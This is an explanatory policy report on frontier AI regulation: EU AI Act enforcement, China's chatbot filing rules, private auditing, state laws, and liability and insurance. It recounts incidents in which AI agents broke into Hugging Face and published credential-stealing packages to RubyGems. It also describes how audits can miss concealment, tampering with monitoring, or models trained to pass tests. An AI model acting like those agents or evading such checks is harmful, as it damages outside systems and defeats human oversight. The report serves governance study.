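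As far as press accounts show, by early December the Commission had not found any developer in breach, fined anyone or withdrawn a model. Four months is too short to call this a failure. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) that orders to correct a problem would outnumber large fines in the first year. He thought an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

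The AI Office may have too few staff to use its powers well. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Political pressure may also restrain the office. After the Commission fined Google in July under a different law, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs, so withdrawing a leading American model could cost European exporters a great deal.

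Employees can report their company to the office anonymously, and businesses that build on a model can complain to it about the model's developer. But the complaints tool for the general public does not cover the rules on general-purpose models, so a person harmed by a company's experimental agents cannot use it to accuse the company of breaking those rules.

### Incidents that developers may not have to report

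OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, but the EU AI Act may not have required it to. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* attributes this uncertainty to the Act's definition of a "serious incident". Lawmakers wrote the definition for finished AI products and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The break-in fits only if stolen or damaged data counts as harm to property, and lawyers usually take "property" here to mean physical objects.

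The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice both add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list. LawAI considers this the right reading, because the reports are meant to tell officials about dangers they could not otherwise see. But neither document binds a court or clearly defines how serious a breach must be.

OpenAI did not report an earlier incident, in May 2026, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. The company has not disclosed whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. It may have believed in good faith that the reporting duty did not apply, but officials cannot investigate incidents they do not know about.

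Unreleased models create a second gap, because the Act applies mainly to models on the EU market. An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on public sale on 9 July, was also involved, and LawAI argues that this brought the whole incident within the Act. If every agent had run on the internal model, OpenAI would have had a much better case for staying silent.

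The Commission counts some internal use as placing a model on the market, for instance when a company needs the model to provide a service to customers. It is less clear whether using a model for AI research counts. Kwon and Casper write that for an internal model, the AI Office mainly sees the company's general safety framework, because companies owe the detailed report only when they place a model on the market.

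LawAI wants the Commission to state that attacks by a model and some near misses count as serious incidents. It also suggests protecting companies from penalties when they report incidents, as aviation regulators do. That would probably bring in more reports, but companies would have less reason to prevent accidents if the protection also covered the carelessness that caused them.

### How a Chinese company gets a chatbot approved

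China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services for the public in mainland China, but not to models that a company only develops or uses internally. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people has to go through a security assessment and a filing, and in practice that includes almost any public chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs the process:

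1. The company checks its training data, tests the model and writes a security assessment.
2. It sends the assessment to the CAC's provincial office, along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. The provincial office examines the documents and tries out the model. If it is satisfied, it passes the application to the national CAC.
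4. The national CAC makes the final decision and gives the service a filing number. The regulator publishes the names of services that have passed.

A company that builds an app on somebody else's filed model usually needs only a simpler registration with the provincial office.

China's filing requirement works much like licensing, because a company that opens an unfiled chatbot to the public risks an order to shut it down. The Interim Measures set no deadline for a decision on a filing, and companies generally have to allow several months.

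China's cybersecurity standards committee set the pass marks in a technical document issued in February 2024. Most of the document's contents became part of a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in November 2025.

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
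| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The requirement in the last row prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses every sensitive question. The test questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, so the chatbot must be able to discuss them acceptably.

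The CAC had approved 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, and it has approved hundreds more since. These are counts of services, not frontier models, and many of the services are small or specialised.

### Content and dangerous capability

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first is political and other content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The others are discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for uses such as medicine.

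None of the five groups covers a model's ability to hack or to help make a biological weapon. The 2024 document told developers to pay attention to such dangers, and to models that might deceive people or copy themselves, but it set no test for any of them. A pass mark of 90 per cent also makes sense only for content, because insulting answers to one question in ten are unpleasant, while a single correct answer about how to make a virus more contagious might be enough to cause a disaster.

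The EU's rules for the most advanced models target these capabilities, but the companies do the testing. China has a stronger check before public release but mostly uses it to test for other things. A government that wanted to adapt the Chinese procedure to frontier safety would have to replace most of the tests.

The filing rules also do little to control the release of open weights. They cover services for the public in mainland China, so a Chinese company can put weights online for the rest of the world without filing them as a service. Anyone who then uses the weights to run a public chatbot in China has to go through the CAC. Developers abroad may also remove a model's content restrictions. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

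### What the two systems did to the pace of release

Europeans have sometimes had to wait for AI products, but the best-known delays began before the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models applied. Google opened its chatbot Bard to Americans in March 2023 and to people in the EU in July, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised questions. Italy's regulator kept ChatGPT offline for about four weeks that spring. In 2024 Meta withheld a new Llama model from the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment, and its main dispute with EU regulators was over the use of personal data for training. These cases are good evidence that privacy law can delay a launch, but they provide little evidence about the effects of the AI Act.

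OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the Act's rules took effect, and Europeans got it at the same time as Americans. One launch doesn't prove that the rules have no effect, particularly since the Commission could not yet fine anyone. A company might also delay a launch without saying so, or spend money on compliance instead of research. But in 2026 the US government caused the clearest interruptions for European users. They lost access to Fable in June because of the Commerce Department's letter, and the government's request to OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 for everyone.

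The evidence of delay is stronger in China. Baidu introduced its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but limited access to invited users and business customers. It opened the service to the public on 31 August, about two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect, and several competitors opened theirs on the same day. The companies are very unlikely to have all finished their products at once, so they were probably waiting for approval. The rules delayed Baidu's public release by at most five and a half months, and perhaps by less, because the company may have needed some of that time to improve the chatbot or find enough computing power.

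Later launches went faster. In January 2025 DeepSeek added R1 to its public app on the day it published the weights, so a company that has already been through the approval process apparently does not have to wait months for every new model. Foreign companies have had more trouble. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that the CAC was holding up the AI features Apple had developed with Alibaba for Chinese iPhones. Americans had been using Apple's AI features since the previous autumn. The newspaper linked the delay to the trade war. If that is right, the regulator was using a safety review as a bargaining tool.

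Chinese developers have stayed competitive despite the filing system. DeepSeek's R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and programming tests, only weeks after the full version of o1 came out. This shows that mandatory approval is compatible with fast progress, though it may still have slowed Chinese companies, since nobody knows how they would have done without it. American export controls also left them short of advanced chips, which makes the effect of filing hard to isolate. The most likely reason the system has done so little to slow them is that it begins after training. A company can keep improving its next model, and use it internally, while officials are still questioning the last one.

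## Licensed private auditors

In the EU and China, a government body judges whether an AI company has followed the rules. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who criticised the June 2026 review, would give most of that work to private experts. Under his proposal in Hyperdimensional, the government would license auditors, much as it licenses accountants, and the auditors would check the AI companies.

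A federal agency or an appointed council would review applications and license the auditors it trusted. There could be several auditors, perhaps one for hacking, one for biological risks and one for how a company manages AI that helps build its own successor. They would start by checking whether each company follows its published safety framework.

The government could require the largest companies to be certified by these auditors. It could also encourage certification, for instance by giving certified companies some protection from lawsuits or by buying AI only from them. Ball expects the market to add pressure, because few large companies would want a model from an uncertified developer, and uncertified developers would struggle to get insurance.

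Ball has a stake in the proposal. He is affiliated with Fathom, which promotes this kind of verification, and when he wrote the proposal he was about to join OpenAI, one of the companies that auditors would check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for such audits. Ball is one of its more than 40 authors, and several others work for organisations whose business is testing AI models.

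### Why the auditors would be private

Ball's main reason is that good auditors are expensive. The job requires people who could work at a leading AI company, and federal pay is far below what those people earn. Auditors may also need a lot of computing power at short notice, and the law often prevents agencies from buying things quickly.

He also thinks auditors will have to invent much of their method, which government agencies are not known for doing. A yearly inspection like an accountant's would miss most of what happens at an AI company, so auditors may need AI tools that check the company continuously.

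His last reason is that foreign governments may trust a private auditor more than an arm of the US government, which matters because American developers face more and more regulation abroad, particularly in the EU. Brundage and colleagues add that private auditing stops any single institution from having too much power over AI.

Britain's example weakens the argument about pay. According to Brundage and colleagues, its AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while the private evaluators were smaller: METR had at most about 50 employees and Apollo Research at most about 20. A government can therefore hire technical staff if it is willing to pay for them, although the American government has not done so.

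Other governments could plausibly accept the work of US-licensed auditors, but this is uncertain. The EU's Code of Practice already asks its signatories to have their most advanced models evaluated by outsiders, if they can find qualified ones, so an auditor trusted by both the US and the EU could save a company from repeating the same work. But an auditor that could lose its licence for displeasing the US government would not look very independent to EU regulators. Brundage and colleagues suggest addressing this by letting several governments appoint board members of the body that oversees the auditors.

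### Auditing the company instead of the model

Many proposed rules apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Ball would regulate the company instead, partly because such thresholds go out of date as training becomes more efficient. Companies also produce new models constantly, and future models may keep learning after release, with weights that change every day and differ between users. A rule that required a new certificate for each version might effectively ban this kind of learning.

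He also points out that some dangers come from models a company uses only internally, and that much depends on decisions no test of a model would reveal. An auditor of the company could ask, for example, who is allowed to switch off a safeguard and whether they need approval.

Brundage and colleagues describe how an auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the company. The main product may have good safeguards while staff use a riskier version with none. The company may change a filter the week after the audit. It may protect its public service well but leave the servers that store the model weights exposed. An audit of OpenAI's public products in early July 2026 would have missed the unreleased model that was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

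Even a well-run company can train a dangerous model by accident, and a certificate from last spring is little evidence that a model trained since then is safe. Somebody would still have to test each major model before release. The audits would also do little about open weights after their release, and Brundage and colleagues limit their plan to models whose weights stay private.

### One audit from start to finish

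Suppose, in an invented example, that a company's framework contains a promise about models that could help a beginner make a biological weapon. Before it releases one, experts must spend 200 hours attacking the safeguards without getting through. The company has released such a model, and an auditor arrives. On the plan in *Frontier AI Auditing*, the audit would go roughly like this:

1. The auditor and the company agree on the scope. The standard consists of the company's own framework, the law and the best practice in the industry, and the auditor writes down in advance what would count as a pass.
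2. The company gives the auditor the model with and without its safeguards, along with test logs and the records of the decision to release it. The auditor also interviews staff. To protect trade secrets, the auditor may have to work at the company's offices, but the company may not watch the auditor's tests, since it could then train the model to pass them.
3. The auditor repeats some of the company's tests and compares the results. In this case, it finds that the experts did spend 200 hours on the safeguards, but that the company then changed them before the launch.
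4. The company reads a draft and can correct factual errors, but it can't rewrite the conclusions.
5. The board and senior executives get the full report, and in some cases so does a regulator. The public gets a summary, with the auditor's word that it is fair.

The consequences depend on the law. Under Ball's proposal the company could lose its certificate and any legal protection or government contracts that came with it. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This auditor has found that the company broke a promise, but nobody yet knows whether the new safeguards are worse than the old ones, so the model would probably stay on sale while the company repeated the test.

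### Four levels of assurance

A three-week audit proves much less than a three-year one, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far to trust an auditor's conclusions.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the audit can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months to test one system, plus some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
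| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, a partial view inside the main systems, and interviews across the company | Carelessness; selective reporting of good test results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, full access to every model, and the right to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
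| AAL-4, very high | Permanent monitoring by several independent teams, with unannounced visits and checks on the chips | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and, soon, AAL-2 for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 impossible with existing technology. AAL-4 is meant for cases where neither side trusts the other, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

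The two levels that auditors can realistically offer soon both assume that the company is not trying to deceive them. Such audits can catch a careless company but can't be relied on to catch one that is hiding something because a rival is about to overtake it.

The main obstacles to going further are technology, trade secrets and a shortage of people. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on testing frontier AI for safety at independent organisations and government institutes. Money is a smaller obstacle, since a $1 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

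Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to take in outside testers, called embedded evaluators, who would provide part of what AAL-3 requires. Because they work inside the company, they can see an unreleased model and hear about plans for it while there is still time to change them. An auditor who comes once a year might learn of those plans ten months later, after the company has replaced the model.

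An embedded evaluator has no licence, no agreed standard and no power to stop anything. The companies let these evaluators in voluntarily and could send them away. Evaluators may also come to share their hosts' views. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision, and he found that some of its examiners had become too deferential to the large banks they oversaw. Embedded evaluators would therefore be more useful for supplying evidence to a separate auditor than for replacing one.

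### What the state laws require

Signatories to the White House Accord promised to use an outside auditor, but no federal law requires one. Three states have passed laws that come closer to Ball's proposal. Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie also mentions a narrower Connecticut law that covers internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

| Law | In force | What it requires | What it cannot stop |
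|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework and report critical incidents | A dangerous launch that the company's own framework allows |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same | The same |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit | A dangerous launch between two audits |
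| California's SB 813 | January 2027, with criteria due by January 2028 | The state sets criteria for approving auditors | A company that hires no auditor |
| California's AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | AI auditors register with the state | The same |

The safety laws in California, New York and Illinois all require developers to publish reports on their models and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risks, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). A company has to follow the framework it publishes, so breaking one of its own safety promises can now be illegal.

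Only Illinois requires an audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the state based much of it on the California and New York laws. The audit rule applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A developer that passes that threshold later has 90 days to comply.

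The auditor must be an expert in frontier model safety and must examine the company's internal controls as well as its compliance with the law. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that the company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Accountants have such standards, but Brundage and colleagues found no detailed, widely accepted criteria for frontier AI. Unless somebody writes them before 2028, the first auditors will largely have to decide for themselves what a good audit is.

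The penalties are small. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that only just qualifies for an audit, $3 million is 0.6 per cent of yearly revenue, and for OpenAI or Anthropic it is negligible. Bad publicity would probably hurt these companies more than the fine. Like the FRONTIER Act's rules for large developers, the audit rule does not cover laboratories that sell nothing.

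Illinois also gives employees a way to report what an auditor might miss. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who reported a problem every month, and give directors quarterly summaries, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). This could matter a good deal, because an ordinary audit is not designed to catch a company that lies, and an employee may know about the lie.

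Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" and set out how it can suspend them, for instance over a conflict of interest or a misleading report (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to write AI safety standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law drops the commission and has the agency set criteria mainly for the auditors.

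Hiring one of these organisations is voluntary, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. The main legal benefit for a company is that a court may consider an audit as evidence if someone sues over harm caused by AI, though the audit doesn't settle the case. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity.

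Illinois will require audits and California will approve auditors, but neither state does both for frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act would do both, using licensed verifiers.

### When the audited company pays

In Illinois, the developer hires its own auditor. California lets the audited company pay its auditor a market rate as long as the fee does not depend on the result. That rule prevents a company from paying more for a favorable audit, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

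Accounting has long had this problem. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million from advising it, and approved Enron's accounts before the company collapsed in 2001. The problem could be worse in frontier AI, because there are only a handful of companies to audit and each would be a very important client.

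The best evidence on how to fix this comes from an experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, and reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year. The state already certified the auditors, limited how many factories each team could take on, and made them give up a client after three years. An auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate.

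These safeguards did not work. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. When independent engineers remeasured the same pollutants, they found that 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory meeting the legal limit. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below that limit.

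The researchers took 473 factories and randomly chose about half of them for a different system, which ran for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not refuse.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
- Engineers made surprise visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

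Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly when the factory was not paying them, so the change was not due to better auditors joining. The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary), and the dirtiest ones improved most.

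Gujarat's auditors already had licences, so a government that licensed AI auditors and then let companies choose and pay them might get much the same result. Most of the remedy would be affordable, though. If continuous audits cost $5 million a year for each of ten developers, an annual levy of $50 million would pay for all of them.

Some of the remedy is harder to copy for frontier AI. The experiment made all its changes at once, so nobody knows whether the central fund would have worked without the surprise checks. Random assignment needs many auditors who can do the same job, and frontier AI has few, most of whom specialise. Surprise checks would also be harder to interpret. Two engineers who measure the same waste water should get similar numbers, but two honest testers may reach different conclusions about a model because one is better at drawing out its abilities. A conflicting second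 test would therefore be weaker evidence that the first auditor had cheated.

The factories also had reason to fear the reports, because Gujarat's regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity. An honest audit of an AI company may change little if the worst penalty is a $3 million fine.

Brundage and colleagues discuss having auditors paid by insurers, a regulator-run fund or a levy on the industry. They don't choose between these options, because there is little evidence on which would work best, but they want the question settled before the auditing business grows much larger. The legislators who wrote the Illinois and California laws don't seem to have considered it as urgent.

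### The Boeing 737 MAX

Auditors can also fail because the government relies on them too much. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, lets some of an aircraft maker's own employees check designs on its behalf. Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing ended up certifying 96 per cent of the 737 MAX's parts itself.

In both crashes that grounded the aircraft, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor was giving false readings. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about that software. In internal surveys, 39 per cent of the employees who were supposed to represent the FAA said they felt undue pressure from management, and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported a safety concern. Congress limited self-certification and strengthened whistleblower protections in 2020.

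Ball's proposal avoids the most obvious mistake because its auditors would not be employees of the company they checked. But a private auditor with one huge client could feel similar pressure. The case also shows that a government that licenses auditors needs experts of its own to tell a careful report from a careless one, though private auditing would reduce the number it needs.

Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a body to audit the auditors. After Enron's collapse, Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the work of accounting firms and can punish them. An equivalent for AI could have a second team repeat part of an audit with the same access as the first, much as the engineers did in Gujarat. This body could pay its staff more than a government agency does, but the government would approve its standards.

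### Checking a company against its own rules

An auditor who compares a company with its own framework will pass any company that promises little and does it. If the audits had real consequences, companies might make their promises vaguer, because it is much harder to fail a company that promised "appropriate testing" than one that promised 200 hours of expert testing.

Ball accepts that this criticism is legitimate, but replies that nobody yet knows how to write a really good safety standard and that the leading companies are best placed to try. He argues that rules will improve with experience, and that there isn't time to wait for perfect ones. Auditors who worked closely with several companies would also learn quickly which practices were best. After a few years, they or a government agency could turn those practices into a common standard.

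This is a good answer for open questions, such as how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities. It is less convincing where people already know what a company should do, such as testing the same version of the model that it releases, protecting the weights from thieves, and telling the authorities when its agents break into somebody else's computers. A legislature could write these duties into law now and leave the harder questions to the companies' frameworks.

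Another remedy is to let auditors judge the quality of a framework. Brundage and colleagues want them to compare a company with the best practice in its industry, so a company with vague promises would at least get a bad report. They also mention proposals in which the government sets the highest acceptable level of risk and private bodies work out how to stay below it. The government would then make the most important choice, but auditors would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, which none can yet do with much precision.

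## Liability and insurance

Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, can slow a company without anyone auditing its models first, because a company that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent one. The company, which usually knows more about its model than anyone else, decides how long to test it and when to launch it, so no official has to.

### How large the bill has to be

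In the two-firm example, both firms go fast, and each loses 100 as well as the prize if there is a disaster. If a court made them compensate their victims, they would lose more.

| Each firm's loss in a disaster | Best choice if the rival is careful | Best choice if the rival is fast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 220 | Fast | Fast | Both go fast |
| 220 to 287.5 | Fast | Careful | One goes fast |
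| Above 287.5 | Careful | Careful | Both are careful |

When its rival is careful, a firm that speeds up raises its expected winnings from 49 to 72, but also raises the risk of disaster from 2 to 10 per cent. Speeding up is no longer worthwhile if the firm would lose more than 287.5 (23 ÷ 0.08) in a disaster. If a disaster cost outsiders 1,000 and the two firms split the compensation, each would lose 600 in total, which is more than enough to keep both careful.

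Full compensation could also make firms release models too slowly. A developer would pay for all the harm from an early release but collect only part of the benefit, since users gain more from a good model than they pay for it.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a victim has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the company pays for harm it caused even if it was careful.

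Suppose a company tests a model as thoroughly as a court would expect, and a 1 in 1,000 chance remains that the model will do $50 billion of damage. Under negligence the company would owe nothing, so it can ignore this expected loss of $50 million. Under strict liability it would be liable for the damage, so if another month of testing would cost $20 million and halve the risk, the company would have a reason to wait, because it would save $25 million in expected damages. Strict liability therefore affects the pace of release more directly than negligence does.

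Negligence also depends on what judges and juries consider reasonable. If every developer tests for only a few days, a court may accept that as normal, although courts can find a whole industry careless.

In many American states, even under strict liability for defective products, someone harmed by a bad design has to show that a safer design was feasible, which comes close to proving carelessness.

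### When a firm cannot pay

If each firm in the example had only 200 to lose, it would lose no more than that whether a court ordered it to pay 300 or 30,000, so both firms would go fast. A firm that cannot pay what a court might order is "judgment-proof", a problem the economist Steven Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

The chatbot company Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It faced lawsuits that accused its chatbots of encouraging children to harm themselves, and it was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month. It listed assets of between $50 million and $100 million, with liabilities in the same range, and hoped to resolve all the legal claims through the bankruptcy, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. The claimants may have to share whatever is left with the company's other creditors.

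In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) concludes that, among frontier developers, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay $20 billion, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover, but many start-ups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise more money from their investors. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public in what Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* called potentially the largest such offering to date. It could probably survive a $20 billion claim now, but the botnet that Amodei fears could do more than ten times as much damage.

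Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, was surprised to find that bankruptcy was not the main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He thinks bigger problems are the race for market share, overconfident founders, and rivals benefiting from safety research they have not paid for. If he is right, ensuring that developers can pay for accidents will not slow them much, and an insurer would also have to change how developers behave.

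### What an insurer would do

Suppose the law requires each firm in the example, which has 200 to lose, to buy insurance for another 100. If the insurer charges exactly the expected cost, the premium would be 2 if both firms were careful and 10 if one was fast. A firm with a careful rival would then get 43 by staying careful and 42 by speeding up, so it would stay careful.

This works only if the insurer can tell which firms are careful. If it charged every firm the same premium, a firm would get 7 more by speeding up, and the insurer would bear part of the added risk, a problem economists call moral hazard.

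Insurers have several ways to reduce it. They can charge riskier customers more, as nuclear insurers do after assessing a power plant's engineering, and make customers pay the first part of any loss. They can inspect customers regularly. Some insurers already run simulations to see how often an AI model makes mistakes before they cover it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. They can also refuse to cover a developer until it fixes a problem, such as poor protection of its model weights. If insurance were compulsory, a developer that no insurer would cover could not operate, so insurers would have power much like a licensing agency's.

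Insurers have sometimes used these tools well. American car insurers ran crash tests long before the federal safety regulator did, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. But some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who kept damaging findings about policyholders secret, which reduces what the insurers pay without making anyone safer.

Trout uses cases like these, together with economic theory, to work out when insurance reduces harm. Frontier AI meets some of his conditions.

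| Condition | Why it matters | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The victims are mostly outsiders | Customers already punish products that hurt them | Yes, for catastrophes |
| There are a few large policies | The insurer can afford to study each customer closely | Yes, if the law requires enough cover |
| The harm is accidental | Insurers have little influence over criminals | Partly, since criminals may misuse models |
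| Liability is clear, stable and preferably strict | Otherwise, fighting claims in court may cost less than preventing harm | No |
| Insurers can estimate the risk | They cope badly with dangers that nobody has thought of | Partly |
| The insurer specialises in the industry | It gains more from its own safety research | Not yet |

He would therefore require only a few major developers to buy insurance, and only for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, they would all buy it from one mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Its members could vote on one another's safety practices, and government approval would protect them from antitrust claims for doing so. But the members could also set terms that a new competitor could not meet, so a regulator would have to oversee the mutual too.

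### Harm too large to insure

Insurers do not currently sell enough cover for AI risks. Hindustan Times reports that Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, provides up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. The head of a specialist AI insurer told the newspaper that the biggest companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

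Insurers can cover house fires because few houses burn down in the same week, but an error in a popular AI model could hurt thousands of businesses at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could handle a single $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims caused by one AI provider's error (The Decoder, *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*). By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 clauses excluding generative AI from general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law.

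A law requiring $20 billion of insurance today might work as a ban. A government could start with a lower requirement and raise it as the insurance market grew, but until then the largest losses would remain uninsured.

### The Price-Anderson Act

Nuclear power raised the same problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover a major accident and companies would not build reactors without cover. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. In its present form it pays for an accident in stages:

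1. The plant's operator must carry about $500 million of private insurance for each site.
2. If the damage is greater, the operators of all American commercial reactors share the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor. With the first layer, this makes about $16 billion.
3. Above that, the operators' liability ends, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

After a serious accident, operators cannot use most of the usual legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence. The scheme also covers the operator's suppliers, so victims do not have to work out which company made the faulty part.

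The first layer was enough to cover the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, for which insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. A disaster like Fukushima would far exceed both layers. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated Fukushima's total cost at about $190 billion.

An operator has no financial reason to prevent damage above a liability cap, but a high enough cap can still keep the operator careful. In the two-firm example, where a disaster already costs each firm 100, both firms would be careful if damages were capped at 200 but would go fast if they were capped at 100.

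Trout proposed a similar scheme for AI in an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Developers alone would be strictly liable for a defined set of catastrophes, up to a cap well above what they could pay by themselves, and would have to carry insurance. Putting all the liability on one party makes lawsuits simpler and insurance cheaper. But a bank or hospital would then face less legal risk for using a model recklessly.

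Pooling would be harder for AI because there are far fewer developers than reactors. If eight developers had to provide $16 billion between them, each would owe $2 billion. Pooling would give them a reason to care about one another's safety, though this incentive was not enough at first in the nuclear industry. Operators had been responsible for each other's largest losses since 1975, but Trout notes that they set up an effective body to police themselves only after the Three Mile Island accident.

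### Proving the cause

A victim usually has to show which company's model did the harm, and most of the evidence is on that company's computers. Hugging Face discovered a break-in, but OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. If a criminal had used an altered copy of an open-weight model, Hugging Face might never have learned which model it was, and the developer could have argued that the criminal was to blame.

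Blame is also hard to divide when responsibility is shared. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) gives the example of healthcare, where people make decisions with an AI system's help. Trout thinks that under existing law, developers would probably escape liability for many harms that arise when AI agents from several companies interact.

Each of these problems weakens the deterrent. In the two-firm example, a firm already loses 100 in a disaster, and courts have to make it pay more than 187.5 on top of that to keep it careful. If victims could prove their case only half the time, the awards would have to exceed 375.

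### Payment after an irreversible loss

Liability can prevent some fatal accidents because companies want to avoid paying compensation, although compensation comes only after the harm and cannot bring back people who have died. This deterrent fails if managers think a disaster is too unlikely to worry about, or if the disaster would leave nobody to sue.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). If an AI system causes limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, he wants courts to add punitive damages for the larger risk. A company would then pay for near misses while it was still in business. Supreme Court precedent is an obstacle, because the Court has held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times compensatory damages.

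### Lawsuits and investigations in 2026

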